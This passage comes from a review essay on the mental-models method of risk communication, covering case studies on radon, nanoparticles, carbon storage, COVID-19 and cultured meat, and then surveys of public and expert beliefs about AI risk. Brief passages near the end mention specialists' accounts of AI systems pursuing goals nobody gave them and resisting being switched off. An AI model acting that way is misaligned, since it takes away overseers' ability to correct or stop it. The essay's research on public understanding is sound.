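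Read and Morgan contrast this with physics and probability, where teachers find mistaken ideas very hard to change. They suspect that people had no theory of how magnetic fields spread, so the new information had nothing to compete with. If so, the success is little evidence that the approach can do the harder task it was designed for, which is to change an explanation people already rely on, such as the idea that radon is like toxic waste. The finding that the manner of explaining didn't matter also weakens the case for the approach, though the interviews may still have helped to discover the mistake.

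People without a firm theory may also be easy to influence. In *Perception of Risks From Electromagnetic Fields*, a study outside the twelve, MacGregor, Slovic and Morgan (1994) asked people to judge various risks before and after reading a brochure about these fields. Particular passages strongly influenced what readers believed about the harm the fields might do. Scientists had not yet established whether the fields did any harm, so a writer's choice of which findings to mention could largely decide what readers believed.

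### Weaknesses in the tests

One of the three main weaknesses of the comparisons is that researchers seldom say how the rival messages were designed. A full mental-models study takes a lot of time and money, so the useful comparison would be with a cheaper method, such as having a good writer test a draft on a few readers. Boase and colleagues could not say whether the approach works better than any specific alternative, because the studies almost never identified one.

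Another problem is that the people who wrote the message usually wrote the test. Suppose a true-false test has sixty questions, and the new brochure covers all of them while the old one covers only forty. A reader who learns everything in the new brochure will get sixty right. A reader who learns everything in the old one will get about fifty, by guessing on the other twenty. The test would show a clear advantage for the new brochure even though both taught their contents equally well.

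Downs and colleagues defend tests of this kind by arguing that they cover the information relevant to people's decisions, which standard knowledge tests may not. That is a fair reply if the twenty extra questions matter, because then the old brochure should score lower. But the expert model determines which questions matter, so the test can't reveal a mistake in that model. Boase and colleagues suggest also asking people how well informed they feel. This measure would be independent of the expert model, though a confident but misleading leaflet would probably score well on it.

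Finally, few of the participants belonged to the intended audience. Boase and colleagues count only four studies that tested the message on the people it was for. The radon brochures went to undergraduates, few of whom would have had a basement to test. Recruiting the right people can be difficult. When British researchers posted questionnaires about workplace chemicals to small companies, only 7 to 12 per cent came back.

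The published record may also make the approach look better than it is. Boase and colleagues looked only at peer-reviewed articles in English, and studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. Seven of the twelve studies had at least one of the approach's developers as an author, although their results were no more favourable than the others'. Only six reported comparing expert and public beliefs before writing the message, so it is often unclear how much of the procedure a team followed.

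More recent work fixes some of these faults. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science* (Røislien, O'Hara and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for a Norwegian project on pandemic messages. The team planned to interview experts and about ten to fifteen members of the public, have professional filmmakers turn the findings into videos, and then test the videos in randomised trials. They expected short videos with props to be easier to understand than longer, more scientific ones, but less trusted. Trials like these can show which kind of video works best, but not whether the interviews helped. To test that, the team would also need a video by equally good filmmakers who had not seen the interviews.

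### Hazards that people can't avoid on their own

Researchers studying radon messages can avoid many of these problems by counting how many homeowners test their basements or by measuring the gas. Nobody can measure whether a reader has avoided an AI catastrophe, so any test of a message about one has to rely on what people know, think or choose.

Boase and colleagues suggest that attitudes may be a better measure than behaviour for technologies that affect a whole society, as in the space study. They add that a change in attitudes counts as success only if the message was meant to produce one, and communicators disagree about whether messages about AI should aim for that. The evidence that mental-models messages change attitudes is inconsistent. The space brochure had no detectable effect on attitudes, and messages about what producers feed to salmon had mixed effects on whether people accepted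 the practice.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a mental-models message can teach people specific facts about an unfamiliar technology, at least for a short time. How long the knowledge lasts is unclear, because the only two studies in the review that followed people for months were about contraceptive pills and sexually transmitted disease. A message about AI would also depend more on its expert model than a radon brochure does, because there would be no equivalent of a radon reading to reveal a mistake in the model.

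The study of mobile-phone masts offers a partial solution. Siting a mast is a public decision, and the researchers examined both what people knew and whether their choices about it followed the evidence. Someone testing a message about AI could similarly ask readers to choose between proposed regulations and give their reasons. Scoring the answers would still require specialists to agree on what the evidence favours.

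## How has the method been used on technologies whose risks experts did not yet understand?

Radon specialists could tell a homeowner that she was mistaken because they had measured how the gas behaves. Researchers have also tried the mental-models approach on hazards that specialists had measured little or not at all. Each time they had to change part of the method, most often the expert model.

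Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. With *parametric uncertainty*, experts know how a hazard works but not the numbers, such as how fast a stored gas leaks. With *structural uncertainty*, they don't know which causes belong in the influence diagram. The diagram works fairly well without the numbers, because an arrow can be drawn before anyone knows how strong the effect is, but it works poorly when the structure is unknown.

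### Nanoparticles

Nanoparticles are grains of material usually less than 100 nanometres across, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Manufacturers use them in cosmetics, cleaning sprays, food packaging and medicines. Twenty years ago toxicologists suspected that some of them could get past barriers in the body that stop larger grains, but they disagreed about almost every step, including which properties made a particle harmful, how best to measure a person's exposure, and what a particle did once it reached an organ.

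Kara Morgan (2005), in *Development of a Preliminary Framework for Informing the Risk Analysis*, tried to draw an expert model of the risks of nanoparticles before researchers understood them. She interviewed nanotechnology researchers and organized what they told her using the usual structure of a risk assessment. She thought full answers might take years or even decades, and people often have to decide before then. Existing work on ultrafine dust or the debris from medical devices could offer some guidance, though the new particles might behave differently. She hoped the framework would help researchers choose what to study first, and she designed it so that they could add results as they arrived. In effect, she used only the first step of the mental-models approach.

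Flari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2011), in *Expert judgment based multi-criteria decision model to address uncertainties in risk assessment*, pointed out a limitation of Kara Morgan's nanoparticle diagrams. Morgan had no data behind the links and called the diagrams preliminary, so nobody could use them to predict how dangerous a given particle was. A communicator needs to know roughly how strong each influence is, as well as what influences what. Radon specialists could leave decay out of their diagram because they had calculated how little it mattered. Nobody could do that calculation for nanoparticles, so it was unclear which influences a leaflet could safely leave out.

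Flari and colleagues instead tried to quantify the experts' judgments. They invented 26 foods containing nanoparticles and described each on ten criteria, including particle size, solubility, whether the body can digest the particles and how much of the food people eat. They invited 53 specialists, of whom 21 finished the task. Each picked the five products that worried them least and the five that worried them most, and the team worked out which weights on the criteria would best reproduce those choices. To check the model, the team used it to predict rankings they had held back, and then rankings of new products by a partly different group of experts. They called the agreement less than perfect but reasonably substantial. The model predicts only expert opinion, so if the specialists shared a mistaken idea about which particles the gut lets through, it would reproduce the mistake.

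Specialists' views can also differ according to their jobs. Malsch, Subramanian and colleagues (2014) set out to compare the people developing a decision tool for nanomaterials with the regulators, insurers and industrial managers who might use it. No lay people took part. The researchers used the tool's framework in place of the influence diagram, surveyed 13 project members and held 27 telephone interviews. They assumed that these groups would weigh criteria differently, which seems a sensible starting point wherever no single group can speak for "the experts".

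### Carbon capture and storage

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) removes carbon dioxide from power station exhaust and stores it deep underground so that it doesn't warm the planet. When a team at Carnegie Mellon began asking the public about CCS, specialists understood the process well enough but were unsure how long the gas would stay down. In *Public Perception of Industrial Carbon Management*, David Keith (2001) estimated that it would probably stay in rock formations for anywhere from centuries to millions of years. Some proposals at the time would have pumped it into the deep ocean, which exchanges carbon dioxide with the air over about 300 years.

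Interviews usually start with an open question, which is no use if the interviewee has never heard of the subject. Keith, Claire Palmgren and M. Granger Morgan therefore had each person read a short briefing aloud before asking any questions. Hearing it read also helped the team judge how people interpreted it. Keith acknowledged that the briefing inevitably shaped the answers, and hoped that loose questioning and a group discussion would reduce the effect. The briefing breaks the rule against teaching interviewees, so the results describe what people think after one particular introduction, and a different one might have produced different results.

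The pilot had eleven participants, all university staff without science or engineering degrees. At first, four reacted favourably, three unfavourably and two ambiguously, and two thought they had too little information. Seven of the eleven worried that CCS would replace one problem with another. Participants understood CCS through familiar things such as pollution, rubbish, chemical waste and nuclear waste. One remarked, apparently with some sarcasm, that people also promise nuclear waste will be safe for ever.

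Slow leaks bothered the participants less than one might expect from that comparison. One of them reasoned that letting out one or two per cent was much better than letting out all of it. If one per cent escapes in total, storage has nearly solved the problem, but if one per cent of what remains escapes every year, only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after a century. The participant didn't specify which, and an interviewer would know to ask only with a diagram that included the leak rate. Sudden large releases frightened people more. One brought up the *Titanic* as a reminder that experts aren't always right, and another compared such a release to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

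The project grew from there, and two of its members later wrote a guide to using the approach on new technologies. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, match four challenges that practitioners may face with strategies for dealing with them. The carbon project itself shows how far a team may have to depart from the standard procedure. Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2019), in *Reflections on an Interdisciplinary Collaboration To Inform Public Understanding of Climate Change*, tell the story. (Wändi Bruine de Bruin is a psychologist who had worked on the video about sexually transmitted disease, and this Morgan is Granger Morgan.)

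In the first interviews and surveys, few people had heard of carbon capture and storage (CCS), and those who read about it concentrated on the risks. Many also wanted to know how it compared with wind and solar power. The team had planned to explain CCS alone, but instead described ten ways of generating electricity.

Lauren Fleishman Mayer, then a doctoral student, worked with Granger Morgan and specialists in the various technologies to describe all ten under the same headings, including how each one works, what it costs, how safe it is and how much carbon dioxide it releases. The resulting expert model was closer to a comparison table than to an influence diagram. A table helps people choose among options, but it's less good at showing how a particular technology can go wrong. Members of the public who read drafts aloud asked how long each kind of plant lasts, which the specialists had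 counted only as part of the cost. They also found the amount of information overwhelming, so the team gave each technology its own sheet. Mayer added a computer tool that let people put together a workable mix of technologies.

Bruine de Bruin pressed for simpler wording and Morgan for technical detail, and test readers often settled their disagreements. In one example they published, they rewrote a passage by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reducing the schooling needed to read it from about eighteen years to about four on a standard readability formula. Their version says that carbon capture and storage (CCS) puts carbon dioxide deep in the ground. It omits the original's phrase "long-term isolation from the atmosphere" and doesn't mention how long the gas stays there, which specialists had been unsure about. Test readers were unlikely to notice the omission, because a passage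 can be clear without it.

To test the materials, the researchers asked residents of western Pennsylvania to imagine that the governor had put them on a task force to choose cleaner electricity for the state. Participants ranked the technologies alone and then in groups. They did better than chance on true-false questions about carbon capture and storage (CCS), though that is weak evidence that they understood it. They ranked coal plants with CCS above coal plants without it, and group discussion didn't change that.

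Bruine de Bruin and Morgan think people accepted some CCS because the sheets showed them that every option has risks. That is plausible, but the new participants had also been given a goal, to cut emissions, that the first interviewees had not. Testing a group with the same goal and a description of CCS alone would help separate the two explanations. Bruine de Bruin and Morgan add that a technology's proponents may want to present it beside the alternatives, which might even increase acceptance. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, paid for the project. This doesn't make the sheets misleading, but CCS looks like a risk when described alone and an improvement when compared with an ordinary coal plant, so either format influences the reader.

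### COVID-19 in Norway

COVID-19 was difficult to study with this method because the expert model kept changing. Berg, Shortt and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, interviewed 15 unvaccinated people in Norway in February and March 2021. They took the framework for their questions from earlier mental-models studies of influenza and sexually transmitted infections. They based the expert model on what the Norwegian Institute of Public Health was publishing on its website during those months.

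This was quick, and it made sense because the website carried the advice people were supposed to follow. But the website gave one institution's position, not the range of views among scientists. The institute treated droplets as the main route of infection, and spread through the air or by contact as minor. Many participants thought that several routes mattered equally, or that air was the main one. Berg and colleagues list this among the differences between the lay and expert models. Yet in May 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention named breathing in very fine droplets and airborne particles as one of the main ways people caught the virus.

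One participant, a 65-year-old woman who had worked in a surgical theatre, had noticed how far people's breath drifted behind them in the cold and concluded that one metre of distance was much too little. By the expert model of the time, she was overestimating airborne spread, which was considered a minor route. Yet the institute's own pages warned about poorly ventilated rooms, a warning that is hard to explain unless the virus lingers in the air. A team that rushed out a leaflet to correct people like her would have steered them towards a view that was losing support. Berg and colleagues recognised that both the evidence and the expert model were still changing.

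The institute and the participants also differed on points where the science was settled. The institute classed hugging and kissing as contact transmission, while participants who mentioned them associated them with droplets. Half the participants said the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, helped them follow the outbreak. Some of them took it for a correlation coefficient or the number of people infected twice, and no participant understood exponential growth correctly. The institute put the number at two to three for the coronavirus and one to two for flu, a difference that compounds with each round of infection. Starting from one case, the tenth round has about 9,500 cases if each case leads to 2.5 others, compared with 58 if each leads to 1.5.

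Some behaviour that seemed to come from a gap in knowledge was a deliberate choice. A 67-year-old woman had her grandchildren visit when they had cold symptoms. She knew the risk but had decided that she could not go a year without cuddling them, so explaining transmission to her again would have been pointless.

### Cultured meat in Singapore

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells in a laboratory or factory, and Singapore was the first country to approve its sale. Ho, Ou and Ong (2023), in *Exploring the general public's and experts' risk and benefit perceptions*, held four online focus groups there in 2022. Three groups had a total of 29 members of the public, and the fourth had 11 scientists who worked on cultured meat or related techniques. All four groups discussed the benefits and risks to individuals and society, and the scientists' discussion served as the expert model.

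The scientists and the members of the public both thought that cultured meat could make Singapore's food supply more secure, and both worried about its price and its long-term effects on health. They differed on the risks to society. Members of the public talked about health across the whole population and about whether Muslims and others with dietary rules could accept the product, while the scientists talked about companies losing their investment if few people bought it.

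Ho and colleagues found a wider range of concerns among the public than among scientists, but the three public groups, which met for about two hours each, had far more time to raise topics than the single group of scientists. The scientists' professional interests probably contributed to the difference too. Ho and colleagues cite a similar result for rice that breeders had altered with radiation or chemicals, in which experts kept to risks that the legal framework could assess and consumers raised environmental risks that fell outside it. If the expert model comes only from people who develop a technology, a lay concern like religious acceptance will show up as an extra belief and could easily be misclassified.

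Ho and colleagues also describe some public beliefs as misconceptions. Confusing cultured meat with plant-based meat is clearly one. They contrast the public's belief that cultured meat is better for the environment with the doubts of experts, who thought the evidence insufficient. That shows that the public was overconfident, but not that it was wrong. For a new technology, a table like the radon one needs a column for beliefs that nobody can yet confirm or refute, in addition to its column for mistaken beliefs.

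### Asking people where uncertainty comes from

When experts are uncertain, people will have beliefs about that uncertainty too. For *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), researchers in New Zealand asked 31 people where uncertainty in natural hazards science comes from. Eleven were scientists, ten had either a science degree or a job in science but not both, and ten had neither. The participants made maps by writing their answers on sticky notes, grouping the notes and drawing links between the groups. The researchers compared the three sets of maps with each other, not with an expert model, and did not define uncertainty in detail.

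| Participants | Notes per person | Groups of notes | Links between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay public | 22.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Some science background | 21.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Scientists | 18.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

The researchers take the pattern to mean that people with more scientific training have better-organised ideas about uncertainty, but the scientists may have been more used to drawing boxes and arrows. Four of the ten lay participants said that all their groups were related. That may well be true, but it produces few lines on paper. The researchers also had to infer some of the links in the lay group's combined map from recordings.

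The content of people's answers is more useful to a communicator than how neatly they organized it. Scientists wrote about measurement error and the limits of computer models, which the lay participants didn't mention. Only the lay group treated trust as a separate topic, though some people in the other two groups mentioned it under other headings. Lay participants asked whether the government was as trustworthy as an independent institute, whether politics had influenced the research, and whether the scientist could explain things well. A scientist who responds to doubts by explaining the margin of error may therefore miss the listener's concern, which could be who paid for the study or chose the question.

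### A hazard that has never occurred

Researchers can evidently hold useful interviews about something that hasn't happened. The people who read about carbon capture and storage (CCS) had no experience of it, but they reasoned from nuclear waste and Three Mile Island. The Norwegians started from seasonal flu, and one Singaporean compared cultured meat with diet soda, believing soda was harmful only in large quantities. Anyone writing about an unprecedented hazard should expect readers to compare it with something familiar, and should find out what that is before choosing another comparison.

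Beliefs about timing also matter, because a person who expects to be able to fix a problem later has less reason to act now. Bruine de Bruin and Morgan describe surveys that asked 116 people around Pittsburgh and 1,013 people online how long the air would take to return to its pre-industrial state if the world stopped emitting carbon dioxide today. The surveys asked the same question about ordinary air pollution. Respondents gave similar answers for both, although much of the carbon dioxide would stay for hundreds of years. Bruine de Bruin and Morgan fear that people will therefore put off cutting emissions until climate change becomes serious. Asking people whether they expect to have time to put things right would be just as useful for other hazards that lie mostly in the future.

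The treatment of the expert model transfers less easily to AI. In the carbon and COVID-19 cases, specialists mostly disagreed about sizes and rates. One might expect stored gas to stay underground for centuries and another for millions of years, but both could accept a diagram in which it leaks through the rock. The researchers in the Norwegian study already knew that the virus made people ill. Scientists were also continually collecting evidence, so they had a fair chance of finding errors in the expert model.

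Cultured meat and nanoparticles are harder cases because experts could not say whether some of the suspected harms were real. But researchers can look for those harms in laboratories, and later in people who have eaten the product, without waiting for a disaster. AI specialists disagree about whether a catastrophe could happen at all, and they can't settle the question by letting a small one happen. Nanoparticles are the nearest precedent, because experts were unsure of the chart's structure as well as its numbers. Kara Morgan, Flari and Malsch all consulted specialists about nanoparticles, but their work includes no example of a message for the public based on such a chart.

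## What have studies of people's understanding of AI risk found so far?

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies all five steps of the mental-models approach to AI catastrophe, though a thesis or agency report may have escaped notice. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) charts how an AI far more capable than people might cause a disaster, and where someone could intervene to prevent it. The chart combines influence diagrams with fault trees, which show which combinations of events would cause a failure. It could serve as a draft expert model, but no one seems to have interviewed lay people and compared their beliefs with it. Researchers who study the public have mostly asked about AI in general, or about products that people already use.

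### Interviews with the public and with experts

Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closest to the interview step in *Reflection of Its Creators*, for which they interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. Their questions start broadly, as the mental-models approach recommends. The interviewer asks what comes to mind when the person hears "artificial intelligence", then what AI is used for, what it does well and badly, whether the person trusts it, and what it will be able to do in the future. The interviewer asks only later whether anything about AI worries them. The next questions are about data privacy, so interviewees who mention privacy after that point may not have thought of it on their own.

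The experts and the public both kept returning to the traits that separate humans from machines and to the fact that people make and use AI. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the two groups saw AI in similar ways but expressed their beliefs slightly differently.

The similarity between the experts and the public may be partly due to who took part. Twenty of the 25 members of the public had a university degree, none was 60 or older, and 11 described their knowledge of AI as moderate. Six of the 20 experts rated their own knowledge as moderate or lower. A survey of people who had barely heard of AI might have found a larger difference.

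The questions also limit what the comparison can show. Jensen and colleagues asked both groups the same questions, apart from an extra one for the experts about their jobs, and none of the listed questions was about how a harm would come about. The study therefore compares two sets of opinions, without a chart of causes to check the public's beliefs against. Twenty-five interviews will usually bring out the common beliefs, but only those the questions prompt people to express, and the interviewers did not ask about catastrophe.

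Shirley Ho, who led the Singaporean study of cultured meat, has made a more direct comparison. In *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, Ho and Goh (2025) held seven focus groups in Singapore about AI in self-driving cars, with drivers, non-drivers and people who develop the technology. They sorted what people said into attributes of the technology and environmental, economic, personal and societal consequences of using it. All the groups saw benefits in transport services that use self-driving cars. The groups differed notably on risks, both from the technology itself and to society.

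Developers of self-driving cars know a lot about how the software fails, but they also have a stake in people riding in the cars. The cultured-meat study has the same weakness, because scientists who worked on the product supplied the expert model. Focus groups also make it hard to tell what each member believed beforehand, because members hear each other's ideas. For self-driving cars, at least, people will eventually be able to count crashes and see whose model was closer.

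Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool that matches a new AI product with past incidents involving similar products. Their original scheme compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the industry. They then watched 21 people familiar with AI use the tool and collected diagrams of how these people judged a product's risks. The participants' feedback led to 13 more features, including existing safeguards, the vulnerable groups affected and the laws that apply. This suggests that an insider's chart can leave out many features that even other people familiar with AI consider relevant.

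### Why ratings are not causal beliefs

Ratings let researchers compare far larger groups. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) and 119 academics who work on AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become, and each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, usefulness, and whether the development would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

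| Average rating | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The academics thought the developments more likely, safer and more useful than the public did, although they too rated the developments slightly negative overall. But the public considered three statements more likely than the academics did: that AI would destroy humanity, that humans would no longer be able to control it, and that it would make people lonely.

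That finding bears directly on AI catastrophe, but it needs some caution because each participant rated only 15 statements. About 25 academics rated any one statement, compared with about 230 members of the public. If individual ratings vary as much as the overall figures suggest, the academics' average for a single statement could be off by about 26 points in either direction. Random error of this size would also spread the academics' averages more widely, but Brauner and colleagues interpret the wider spread as a sign that experts have a more differentiated view. The groups differed in other ways too. Nearly four in five academics were men, compared with about half of the public, and the academics' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The academics answered in English and the public in German.

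Brauner and colleagues used the *psychometric model*, which measures how risky or useful people find things and is used to compare many hazards at once. Even perfect ratings of this kind would not be mental models in the Carnegie Mellon sense. Fischhoff also helped develop the psychometric model, more than a decade before the mental-models interviews.

Separate ratings don't show how respondents think risks are causally connected, as the arrows of an influence diagram do. Suppose a respondent rates both the loss of human control and the destruction of humanity as likely. She may think that the first would lead to the second or that both would follow from companies racing each other, or she may be pessimistic about everything on the list. To find out, a survey researcher would have to ask a conditional question, such as how likely she would consider destruction if she learned that people could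 always regain control. An interviewer could ask her how she thinks destruction would happen.

The correlations in the survey have the same limitation. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The link was weaker among the academics, at −0.30. Many lay people may have answered both questions based on a general liking or dislike of AI. Or they may have thought about particular uses and concluded that the risky ones are also useless. The ratings fit either explanation, though the two would call for quite different messages.

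Published reports can obscure this distinction. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, described the survey as an effort to map the mental models of different populations, so a reader could reasonably assume that participants had been asked to explain their answers.

### What people name and what they miss

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), who work at Carnegie Mellon, came closer to studying causes in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, but they did not follow the five-step procedure. They started from a list of ways in which generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, goes wrong. The list comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which traces the harm in reported incidents back to the failures that led to it. Some failures appear in what a chatbot writes, such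 as invented facts (usually called hallucinations). Others happen earlier, when a company gathers data improperly or releases a system without explaining its limits, or later, when someone uses the system maliciously.

Li and colleagues wrote 24 short stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 kinds of failure. In one, a cook asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests one containing a cereal with nuts. Each of 960 American participants got one story. Half read only the beginning and said what might go wrong. The other half also read about the failure and judged how likely something like it was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

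Eight specialists in responsible AI checked whether each story illustrated the intended failure, with four judging each story. At least three of the four agreed on 21 stories. One of the three disputed stories was about a chatbot that claims no African country's name begins with K, which the researchers had called a failure of common-sense reasoning.

When asked what could go wrong, 28 per cent of participants mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27 per cent mentioned invented facts. Few mentioned malicious use, improper data collection or companies not disclosing a system's limits. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to mention data collection, and one of them objected that AI was built on theft. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience themselves. For example, a user can see a made-up reference on her screen but not where the training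 data came from.

This is plausible, although the stories may have exaggerated the effect. Most of them asked participants to imagine themselves using Waso, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have pictured themselves doing harm. Someone who never mentions data collection may also know about it and not mind.

Participants knew more than they volunteered. When they read the whole story, they tended to think failures caused by users were the most likely. Everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso rated that scenario very likely. Similarly, the fishers at Lake Victoria produced more complex models when they had pictures to choose from.

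Li and colleagues also asked people to explain their opinion of AI's effects in general. Forty-three per cent gave only positive comments. Thirteen per cent mentioned job losses, 12 per cent the environment, and 10 per cent a decline in creativity or critical thinking. Mass death and loss of control are not among the common answers the study reports. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and the reason they most often gave was that AI erodes human abilities and connections.

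The American and German findings could both be true of the same people. Someone asked what worries her about AI may talk about jobs, yet still tick "likely" when a researcher shows her a sentence about the end of humanity. If so, how much public concern about catastrophe a study finds depends heavily on whether the researcher or the respondent raises the subject.

Eighty-five per cent of participants in the American survey had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a national survey that Li and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents the country. Lay people also may not share a single mental model of AI. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a British survey of 3,513 adults found that Black and Asian people were much more concerned about some uses, such as facial recognition in policing.

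People who know more about AI do not always see less risk in it. The academics in Brauner and colleagues' survey saw less risk than the public did. But Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Knowing about a technology, using it and making a career of it seem to have different effects, so a message that leaves readers more worried may still have informed them well.

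### Whom people hold responsible

Li and colleagues asked participants, in an open question, who should address the harms of generative AI. Forty-nine per cent named governments or regulators and 47 per cent named AI companies. One participant who named the companies explained, "They built it." Twelve per cent named users and 7 per cent the general public. About three in ten wanted several of these groups to share the work. Few mentioned researchers or independent auditors, and one participant who suggested a council of scientists expected the industry to ignore it.

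People wanted governments and companies to deal with improper data collection, energy and water use, and missing safeguards. They expected users to check what a chatbot says and not rely on it too much, though some pointed out that users can't do this unless someone explains the system's limits to them.

The NIST interviews gave similar results. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, both the public and experts thought that AI systems reflect the values and biases of the people who make them. Both groups objected to secrecy and profit-driven development, and many wanted human oversight where the stakes are high, as in medicine. If people see AI as a product of its makers' choices, it is reasonable for them to hold the makers responsible.

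It is less clear how much responsibility people assign to individuals. Li and colleagues cite an American survey by David and colleagues in which participants assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. That result is hard to reconcile with a survey in which participants mentioned companies four times as often as users.

Support for regulation is not new, either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe for the public. They rejected an unregulated "Wild West" and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. But they were completing a sentence about what they wanted to "make sure" of, and that wording invites answers about rules. People who ask for oversight may or may not have a clear idea of what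 could go wrong without it, which an interviewer would have asked about.

### Which steps researchers have taken

None of the studies so far included writing a message. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) came closest, with an experiment on chatbots and health. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, they cite the mental-models approach as a reason to explain how risks arise and to tie them to decisions people face. They randomly assigned 500 participants to five groups. One group saw only a general disclaimer. The others read cards about the risks of chatbots, either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how chatbots come to make mistakes.

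Among people who did not see the cards, those with a poorer understanding of chatbots trusted them more. Reading the cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, so roughly two thirds of readers trusted them less than the average person who saw only the disclaimer. The health-specific cards reduced trust further. But readers did not become more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with the disclaimer group, confidence was higher only among people who already knew more about AI, and it was lower among those who least enjoy analytical thinking. Bostrom warned of a similar problem with radon brochures, that incomplete information can increase worry without giving people more control.

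The table sets the five studies closest to the approach against its steps.

| Study and subject | Expert model | Interviews | Survey of beliefs | Draft message | Test of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: AI in general | Partly: experts interviewed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ho and Goh: self-driving cars | Partly: developers' focus groups | Partly: focus groups | No | No | No |
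| Li and colleagues: generative AI | Partly: list of failures drawn from reported incidents | No: written answers | Partly: no interviews behind it | No | No |
| Brauner and colleagues: 71 possible developments | No: academics' ratings | No | Partly: ratings only | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues: chatbots and health | Partly: causes linked to risks | No | Partly: short knowledge test | Yes | Yes |

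Even if these five studies together covered every step, they would not make up one mental-models study, because the steps depend on one another and each team asked different people about a different subject. Li and colleagues surveyed people without interviewing anyone first, so they could measure how often people mentioned the failures on their list, and they had to add categories for unexpected answers. The message in the health experiment was not based on interviews about what readers already believed.

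### When the hazard is a catastrophe

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* criticises much earlier work for having too little grounding in real events. Starting from reported incidents is sensible for a faulty product, but a list of past incidents can't include a catastrophe that has never happened. The list does include malicious use, which Li and colleagues illustrate with students generating conspiracy theories and a journalist inventing a fatal train crash. Understanding both stories wouldn't tell a person whether AI could help someone kill a million people.

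Incident reports also provide a check on lay beliefs. Participants in the American survey rated injuries and deaths as less likely than other harms, and Li and colleagues noted that these were the rarest harms in the reports they had collected. Nobody can check a belief that AI catastrophe is unlikely in this way, whatever reasons people give for it, so a coder would have to record it as unresolved, as with the doubtful beliefs about cultured meat.

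If people learn about AI's faults mainly by using it, they will have to base their ideas of catastrophe on something else, most obviously what they know about products. This could mislead them, much as the comparison with toxic waste misled people about radon. Someone who has learned to check a chatbot's answers may assume that careful use is enough protection. Checking ingredients does protect a person with a nut allergy, but using AI carefully doesn't protect the user from what a stranger does with the same system.

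The idea that AI reflects its makers could have a similar effect. It works well for biased hiring software, where the bias often comes from people's past decisions. A person who applies it to loss of control may conclude that AI is safe as long as decent people build it. In some specialists' accounts, though, a system ends up pursuing goals that nobody gave it, despite its makers' good intentions. No study has tested whether people draw this conclusion about decent makers. Finding out would take an interviewer who follows up the remark that AI is "only as good as the people who make it" by asking what would happen if good people made it.

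Interviews would also separate beliefs that sound the same. Three people may each say that AI could get out of control, one meaning that companies are ignoring the law, another that false stories will spread too fast for anyone to correct, and the third that a system will resist being switched off. Only the third is talking about loss of control as the term is used here. A survey would count all three as agreeing, but an interviewer who asks each to say more about "out of control" can place their answers in different parts of the expert chart.

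The common worry about human abilities and connections also needs a follow-up question. Someone who says AI is making people forget how to think may be talking about her son's homework. Or she may expect governments and companies to eventually hand AI decisions that nobody can take back, which is close to what specialists call a gradual loss of human influence. Pew's category would include both answers, but an interviewer could tell them apart by asking where she thinks the trend will lead.

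## What decisions do ordinary people face about AI catastrophe?

Interviews can reveal that two people who fear AI "getting out of control" mean different things by it, but not which fear a message should address, because that depends on what the listener might do. For example, several of the new American laws on AI apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A company lawyer has to know this number because it determines whether the law covers her employer, but a voter doesn't need it. A writer who hasn't chosen which decision a leaflet should help with can't tell whether the number belongs in it, and will probably include whatever the specialists found interesting.

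*Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) makes the same argument about the climate and advises writers to aim at one specific behaviour. Someone deciding whether to back a policy that cuts emissions needs to know what would reduce them, while someone deciding how to protect their house needs to know what weather to expect locally. A leaflet on protecting houses may even work better without the words "climate change", which some conservative readers distrust.

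Radon suits the mental-models approach because the householders who test and repair their homes are the ones who benefit. With climate change, a household can prepare for a flood but can't slow the warming by itself, so the choices that matter most are about policy. Households can do even less about AI catastrophe. Storing drinking water might help after a cyberattack on a water company, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a lasting loss of human control.

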